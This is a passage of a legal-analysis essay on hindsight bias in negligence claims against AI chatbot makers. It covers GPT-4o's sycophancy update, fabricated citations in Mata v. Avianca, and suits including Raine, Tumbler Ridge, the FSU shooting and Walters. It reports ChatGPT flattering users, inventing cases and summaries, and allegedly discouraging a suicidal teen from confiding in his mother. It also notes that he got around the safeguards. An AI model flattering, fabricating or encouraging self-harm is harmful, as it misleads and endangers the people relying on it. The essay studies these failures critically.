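The second report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is unusually helpful on hindsight because it describes what OpenAI knew before the release. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the checks an update had to pass tested for it. Automated evaluations and a trial with some users went well. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

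| What OpenAI had before the release | What it seemed to mean then | What OpenAI made of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Good results on its evaluations | A reason to launch | The evaluations were too narrow to catch flattery |
| Approval from users in the trial | A reason to launch | The trial measured the wrong things |
| Testers' unease | A vague impression about style | A hint of something important |
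| No release test for sycophancy | Not a reason to wait | A gap to close |

Hindsight could most distort judgments of the testers' unease. How much that unease should have worried OpenAI depends on how often testers said similar things about updates that turned out well, and the company doesn't give that figure. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers express unease before 80% of the flawed updates. If they also express it before 40% of the sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5% to about 10%. If they express it before only 5% of the sound ones, the chance rises to about 46%. Someone who reads the remark after the withdrawal will find it hard not to imagine that testers rarely express unease about sound updates.

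Even a 10% chance of a serious flaw can be enough to require an easy precaution. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and a short delay to ask the testers what felt wrong would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The good trial results gave little reassurance, because measuring what users like is unlikely to reveal that a model pleases them too much.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem predates the release. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and that training a model on such preferences can make it more sycophantic. A developer that gave more weight to users' approval in 2025 therefore had a published reason to test for flattery. This argument doesn't rely on the company's later explanation or on what the testers felt.

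Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses part of this problem by barring lawyers from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, though they can use it for some other purposes. The rule covers changes like OpenAI's decision to add sycophancy tests. But some federal courts have let jurors see a company's investigation of an accident even when they could not hear about the repair that followed. Jurors might therefore read OpenAI's statement that it missed something, written after it knew the outcome. They should give more weight to its record of what people said before the launch.

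### An argument from calculable mistakes

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* explicitly moves from explaining fabrication to calling it foreseeable, on the grounds that someone could calculate when it will happen. Its example comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

The calculation uses a single attention head, the part of a model that sets how much weight each earlier token receives. Real models have many. The paper assigns each of four types of content a pair of coordinates (a third is always zero): neutral facts (0.4, −0.3), correct legal reasoning (0.8, 0), the unsettled legal question (−0.2, −0.2) and falsehoods (0.9, 0.5). At each step, the head takes a weighted average of the content so far. It scores each type by multiplying the type's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the average and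 adding the results, then produces the type with the highest score.

The prompt consists of a fact, two pieces of the unsettled question and another fact. The model repeats two facts and then produces six pieces of correct reasoning. At the next step, falsehood scores 0.477 and correct reasoning scores 0.472, so the model starts to fabricate. The paper warns that a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs may trust the tool just before it fails.

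It blames the unsettled question for pulling the model towards fabrication, but its own numbers imply the opposite. Falsehood overtakes correct reasoning when 0.1 times the average's first coordinate plus 0.5 times its second is above zero. Before weighting, each piece of the question contributes −0.12 to that sum, each fact contributes −0.11, and each piece of correct reasoning contributes +0.08. The question therefore delays the fabrication, and correct reasoning brings it on. The same arithmetic gives these results for other prompts and values:

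| Change to the example | Correct pieces before the first falsehood |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Remove the unsettled question | 2 |
| Replace the unsettled question with two more facts | 4 |
| Lower the falsehood's first coordinate from 0.9 to 0.8 | No falsehood ever appears |

With the original values, any sufficiently long run of correct reasoning ends in fabrication, whatever the user asked, but lowering one value slightly prevents this entirely. The authors chose the values by hand for a scenario modelled on a failure that had already occurred, and didn't measure them in a real chatbot. The example shows that a sudden switch is possible in a simple system, but it gives a developer no way to tell which answers will be false.

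Even if the mechanism were realistic, the argument wouldn't show that the failure was foreseeable. A process can be deterministic and still be impossible to predict in practice, as when a rolling die obeys the laws of physics but nobody at the table can calculate where it will stop. To calculate a fabrication in advance, a developer would need the right equations, the values and the user's prompt, which doesn't exist until after release. The calculation also assumes that the model always picks the top-scoring option, but the blood-thinner chatbot draws its tokens at random.

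The paper's practical conclusion is sound for a simpler reason. Its main concern is lawyers' duty to check what they file, and it acknowledges that this duty rests on existing professional rules, not on the new theory. After *Mata* and bar associations' warnings in the following years, any lawyer could foresee from the long record of similar failures that a chatbot might invent a case, even without knowing the cause.

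### Would the explanation have predicted the next failure?

A fair test of an explanation is whether it predicts failures that nobody used to construct it. Suppose the injured man's expert blames online posts that call certain drug combinations harmless. She should first write down which other questions her explanation implies are dangerous. Someone else would then ask the chatbot new questions, some that fit her description and some that don't, and graders would mark the answers without knowing which group each came from.

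A good explanation might flag 10,000 of the year's million questions about drug combinations, including eight of the ten that produced failures. It would then flag 80% of the failures but only about 1% of the safe answers, a rate 80 times as high. Testing 10,000 new questions that fit the explanation should produce about eight dangerous answers, while testing 10,000 that don't fit would probably produce none. At a cent an answer, both tests together would cost $200.

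A vaguer explanation, such as "chatbots repeat whatever is on the internet", would flag all one million questions. It would catch every failure but have a ratio of 1, because it doesn't distinguish the dangerous answers from the safe ones.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each one costs to review. If the company pays a pharmacist $20 to review each of the 10,000 flagged questions, it spends $200,000 to prevent eight injuries that would cost a total of $40 million. If a less specific explanation flagged 1% of the billion queries, or ten million, to catch the same eight failures, the reviews would cost $200 million, and the Hand formula would not require them. But an automatic check at 8 cents per query would cost $800,000, so the less specific explanation could still be worth acting on.

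Some explanations based on a model's internals do lead to such predictions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about people unless features for a familiar name switch that tendency off. When they asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because his name activated those features even though the model had not learned what his papers were. If this explanation is right, the model should fabricate more often about famous people's obscure works than about strangers, and a developer can check this on thousands of names. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model invented facts about a made-up person, which supports their explanation.

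Other researchers are trying to predict how training changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. A method like this might have shown whether the thumbs ratings were encouraging flattery in GPT-4o before the update reached anyone. But the paper was published in December 2026, so a jury can't blame a company for not using the method in April 2025.

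The date when a method became available can be hard to establish. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a method that describes a model's internal activity in text, but it did not publish the method until May. Until then, Anthropic could have been expected to use the method, but even a careful competitor could not. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions for popular open models, so other developers now have less excuse for not using it.

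Having the tool may not be enough, because an investigator usually needs a failure to investigate. An attribution graph starts from a prompt and an answer, and nobody at the chatbot company had seen the dangerous answer before release. The man's expert knows where to look because she has his transcript. For a fair comparison, another expert should get only the model, methods and test results that the company had before release, and the budget that a careful company would have spent. If that expert also finds the problem with drug combinations, the man has good evidence of breach.

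The company may have had enough evidence to start investigating without his transcript. Its testers might have recorded dozens of milder errors about other drugs, and explaining those errors could have led the company to the blood-thinner question. If so, and if the $200 comparison would then have confirmed the danger, the company would have difficulty arguing that the failure was too rare to find.

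## Chatbot injury cases: transcripts, warning flags and error rates in court

No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a generative-AI injury case by December 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced several suits over the deaths of minors but settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). It has since declared bankruptcy, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

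Court records can therefore show what evidence lawyers use, but not yet how jurors respond to it. They also contain statements of very different reliability. An allegation is one side's untested account. A company's admission is good evidence against it. A finding comes from a judge or jury who has weighed the evidence. Of the four cases below, only *Walters v. OpenAI* has produced findings about negligence.

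### Thirty-three suits before one judge

California lets a single judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, but two plaintiffs, including Matthew Raine, opposed it. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later reported 19 suits. By December, 33 were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

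The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But 33 suits don't show how often ChatGPT does this, because nobody knows how many similar conversations never led to a suit.

The suits may also share a cause. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination, they wrote that the first eight cases involved the same product and even the same version. That makes it hard for OpenAI to blame each case on a separate chance failure. But a single decision about one version could also have led to many of the suits, so the 33 suits are not independent evidence of carelessness.

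OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If courts accept this, the stricter rules on defective products would not apply. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal post. The classification matters here because jurors can judge a design in hindsight under California's product law. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that a design can be defective if a jury decides "through hindsight" that its dangers outweigh its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

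A juror in a negligence case makes a mistake by holding the company to knowledge that only the injury revealed, but under *Barker* a juror who does this may be following the law. A wrong estimate of the danger, such as a failure rate guessed from one transcript, is still a mistake under *Barker*.

Failure-to-warn claims depend more on what the company knew. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while the California cases went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that such claims depend on the specific risks known to the defendant, and that the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of harm to others. His approach falls between asking whether OpenAI knew that chatbots can hurt people and asking whether it knew what ChatGPT would tell this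 particular man.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. A court can compare the company's promises with what it knew when it made them, without asking whether one person's injury was foreseeable. But a few appalling transcripts could still make almost any general promise of safety look dishonest in hindsight, whatever the failure rate was.

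### *Raine v. OpenAI*: quotations, flags and the full history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes replies in which ChatGPT advised him not to confide in his mother and suggested that it knew him better than his brother did.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's own records, which allegedly show that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

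OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directing Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had suicidal thoughts before he began using ChatGPT, and that he got around its safeguards.

The quotations and OpenAI's total can both be accurate. Suppose ChatGPT directed him to help exactly 100 times, each time in reply to a different flagged message. Those 100 replies might include the replies to all 23 of the highest-scoring messages, or to none of them. Jurors would have good reason to judge the company differently in these two cases, even though the total is the same. They need to see ChatGPT's reply to each flagged message, in order.

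When one side presents part of a conversation, section 356 of California's Evidence Code lets the other side bring in the rest on the same subject. That should stop either side from winning with a misleading excerpt, but jurors still won't learn from it how ChatGPT answered other people who wrote similar things.

Counting how often a word appears can mislead, even when the count covers the whole chat history. The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide, so some of the messages the parents count may also be among the more than 100 that OpenAI counts as directing him to seek help.

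A newer suit in the same proceeding has a similar problem. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. According to Focal News, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic philosopher and Roman emperor. Many harmless conversations about Stoicism would include these words, so the count is weak evidence on its own. The lawsuit makes a much more serious allegation, that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

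The flags in the Raine case are stronger evidence than any word count. If the software's scores were accurate, at least half of the 158 messages that scored between 50% and 90% concerned self-harm, as did at least nine tenths of the 23 that scored higher, which makes about 100 correct warnings. Unlike the blood-thinner company, OpenAI can't blame a single rare draw, because the warnings continued for months.

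The software recorded the flags before anyone knew the outcome, but hindsight can affect how unusual they seem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week, which is about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. Jurors would need to know how many other accounts had as many flags as Adam's.

Suppose 5,000 accounts a week reach 20 flags, and a trained reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each account. The reviews would cost $150,000 a week, or about $8 million a year. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, preventing one a year would justify the expense under the Hand formula. If 500,000 accounts a week reached 20 flags, the reviews would have to prevent about 78 deaths a year. These figures are invented, but OpenAI could supply the real number of accounts from its logs.

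OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could help it on causation, since he might have died even without ChatGPT. It helps less on foreseeability, because if he described those thoughts to ChatGPT, the company's system had more warning of the danger. The 100 directions to seek help have the same drawback, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of risk and then continued the conversation.

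In an amended complaint, the Raines also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules for conversations about suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. If internal documents support this, jurors could examine decisions that OpenAI made in advance for all its users. They would have less need to infer carelessness from one terrible conversation.

### Tumbler Ridge and the accounts that nobody remembers

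In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account because of content about violence. In February 2026, the person behind it carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has admitted that it did not tell the police when it banned the account. It said the account had not met its threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had urged the company to contact the police, but no court has yet tested that claim.

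The ban doesn't prove that OpenAI expected a shooting. Banning an innocent user does little harm, so a company can reasonably ban someone even when the chance of violence is tiny. Reporting a user to the police can do more damage, because it exposes private conversations and may send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

Whether OpenAI should have made the report depends partly on how many similar accounts lead to no violence. No published count seems to answer this, so every number in the following example is an assumption:

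- The company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content.
- Four of their users go on to carry out a serious attack.
- Employees urge a report on two of those four accounts, and on 1% of the others.
- A report gives the police a 1 in 10 chance of stopping an attack that would cost $100 million.
- Each report has a burden of $10,000, including police time and the harm to people who planned nothing.

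| Accounts the company reports | Reports a year | Chance that the user attacks | Expected harm prevented per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every banned account | 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 |
| Accounts that employees want to report | 202 | 1 in 101 | $99,000 |

Under the Hand formula, the company doesn't have to report every banned account, because the burden ($10,000) exceeds the expected harm ($2,000), but it does have to report an account when employees urge it to. Even then, 100 of every 101 people reported would never have attacked anyone. A juror could therefore be right to call the company's silence negligent, even if the juror is wrong to think the company knew a shooting was coming.

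If employees instead urge a report on a fifth of the harmless accounts, the chance that an account they want reported leads to an attack falls to about 1 in 2,000, and the expected benefit of each report falls to $5,000. The company could then reasonably stay silent. A plaintiff who proves that employees wanted to call the police should therefore also find out how often they had wanted to before, and what happened to those users.

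OpenAI's critics can fairly answer any complaint about hindsight by pointing out that employees warned about this account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Unlike an expert who studies the conversations after the attack, those employees didn't know what would happen. The base rate affects how much weight their warning deserved, but they still gave it before the attack.

Messages from the time would be better evidence of the discussion than testimony from the people involved. Ash's students' memories of their own predictions shifted towards the actual result in only a week. An employee who felt uneasy in June could sincerely remember having been sure, and a manager who decided against a report might remember the case as closer than it was.

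The eight months between the ban and the shooting also give OpenAI a limited defence. The threshold required an imminent risk, so employees may have applied the rule correctly. A jury could still decide that the rule itself was careless, because someone who describes violence in detail may be dangerous long before an attack is imminent. The police may also have a better chance of preventing an attack if they learn of the danger early.

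After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now report such an account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Both statements came from people who knew about the deaths, so they are weak evidence of what a careful company would have done in June. British Columbia's Apology Act also prevents a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault. Lawyers can still ask why the company hadn't loosened its criteria sooner, but they would need evidence from before the shooting to show that it should have.

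### What OpenAI could have known about the Florida State gunman

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, she alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner information for the attack. A survivor filed another federal suit in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

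Joshi said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" and that it was only a matter of time (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Both could be right about what OpenAI could foresee, because Joshi is talking about the chance that some user would commit such a crime, and OpenAI is talking about the chance that this user would.

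Breach depends on whether a careful company would have recognized the conversation as dangerous. According to Legal Reader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Joshi argues in the complaint that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, should have realized where the combination of Ikner's inputs would lead. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources.

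Hindsight bias is especially hard to avoid when the evidence is a combination of questions. Someone who knows about the shooting can easily pick out the questions that fit a plan and overlook the rest. Students, hunters and novelists may ask some of the same questions, but the complaint doesn't include their conversations. The combination is a warning sign only if it is much more common among people who go on to attack someone than among everybody else.

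The words "by extension" also leave out a step. Software processed Ikner's questions, but that doesn't show that any employee saw them. To prove negligence, Joshi would need to show that a careful company would have had a system to alert someone to such conversations.

The cost of such a system depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one user in a million each week. With 700 million weekly users, it would raise about 700 false alarms a week, or 36,400 a year. If each report to the police imposed a burden of $10,000, reporting them all would cost $364 million a year. Paying someone $20 to read each conversation first would cost $728,000, and the company could then report only the few that alarmed the reader.

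OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account two months after the Florida shooting, so it was evidently able to find some violent conversations at about that time. This weakens any argument that detection was impossible, but it doesn't show that the same system would have caught Ikner, because a series of factual questions is harder to recognize as dangerous than descriptions of violence.

OpenAI's other argument, that it had no duty to warn, could end the case before a jury hears it. Courts have long disagreed about whether therapists have this duty. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because it doubted that psychiatrists could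 predict violence. A chatbot company knows its users less well than a psychiatrist knows a patient, but it has a complete, searchable record of what they typed.

If the judge rules that there was no duty, no jury can overestimate in hindsight how likely the shooting was. The mock-juror experiment on a therapist's violent patient suggests that this bias is a real risk. But an early dismissal would leave unresolved whether OpenAI's systems had flagged Ikner's account.

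At this stage the judge generally has to assume the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would be enough to win, so Joshi doesn't yet need to prove how unusual the questions were. OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defence, and Joshi has responded that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

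### *Walters v. OpenAI*: a false answer with no evidence of carelessness

Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement, also survived an early attempt to dismiss his suit when the Georgia court let it continue in January 2024. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed that November, OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. At that stage, Walters could no longer rely on allegations and had to show evidence that could persuade a jury.

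According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters presented no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been negligent.

Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would invent facts. The court rejected this as strict liability. It added that Walters had cited no case in which merely knowing that one can make mistakes was enough to establish negligence. Under his theory, OpenAI could not run a large language model at all, however hard it worked to prevent errors.

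The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion. The only precaution Walters proposed was to keep ChatGPT off the market, so the burden would include the loss of all its benefits to users. To win, he would have had to show that the harm from ChatGPT's errors outweighed those benefits. A plaintiff has a far better chance if he proposes a smaller precaution that would have prevented the particular error.

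The journalist, Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open documents on the internet. When Riehl tried the same link again, he received the false summary. From these facts, Walters could have argued that a careful company would have made ChatGPT refuse every time it could not read a document.

That argument would have been easy to test. An expert could have given the same version of ChatGPT hundreds of links it couldn't open and counted how often it invented a summary. If it did so in half of the tests, ordinary testing before release would have exposed the fault. If it did so once in 100,000 tests, OpenAI could have argued that the failure was a rare chance event.

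Neither side gave the court such a figure. The court had only testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led its industry, which Goldman notes Walters did not try to rebut. But a company can lead its industry and still leave out a cheap check that nobody else uses. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case about lost barges, Hand held that a whole industry may lag in adopting a precaution. He found the tugboats unfit because they lacked working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugboat owners supplied radios.

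*Walters* is a poor guide to injury cases for two other reasons. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the summary was false, and Walters admitted that it had caused him no actual damages. The judge therefore didn't have to consider a serious injury, the kind of outcome most likely to bias a decision. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### The number missing from all four cases

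The decision-makers in these cases saw different kinds of evidence, but none of it included a rate that would put the harm in proportion.

| Case | What the decision-maker has to go on | Position in December 2026 | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | Quoted replies and the company's flags, with OpenAI relying on the full history | Part of JCCP 5431, no verdict | How often ChatGPT replies badly to users with as many flags |
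| Tumbler Ridge | For OpenAI's staff in June 2025, a flagged account | OpenAI admits the ban and the decision not to call police | How often such accounts precede violence |
| Florida State | The parts of one user's conversations that the complaint describes | OpenAI has sought dismissal | How many people ask similar questions and attack nobody |
| *Walters* | One false summary and expert evidence of OpenAI's efforts | Judgment for OpenAI | How often ChatGPT invents a summary of a document it can't open |

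The lack of an error rate can hurt either the plaintiff or the defendant. Walters lost partly because he had to prove carelessness, and one false answer couldn't prove it. Jurors in *Raine* might guess the rate, and after reading months of disturbing messages they could guess much too high. If the real rate is low, OpenAI would then have a strong interest in producing it.

A full chat history is better than an excerpt for judging what happened to one person, but it doesn't show how often the same thing happens to other users. Jurors could read every message Adam Raine sent and received without learning whether ChatGPT treated him unusually. A flag is evidence of what the company's systems detected at the time. To judge whether the company should have acted on it, jurors also need to know how many other flags looked the same.

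In JCCP 5431, Judge Schulman could get some of these numbers by ordering one sample of conversations for all the suits that involve the same version of ChatGPT, much as judges have done in the copyright cases. A random sample of all users would contain few conversations like Adam's, so the court should draw most of the sample from accounts with many self-harm flags, including accounts whose users came to no harm. Clinicians could then grade ChatGPT's replies without knowing which users had died.
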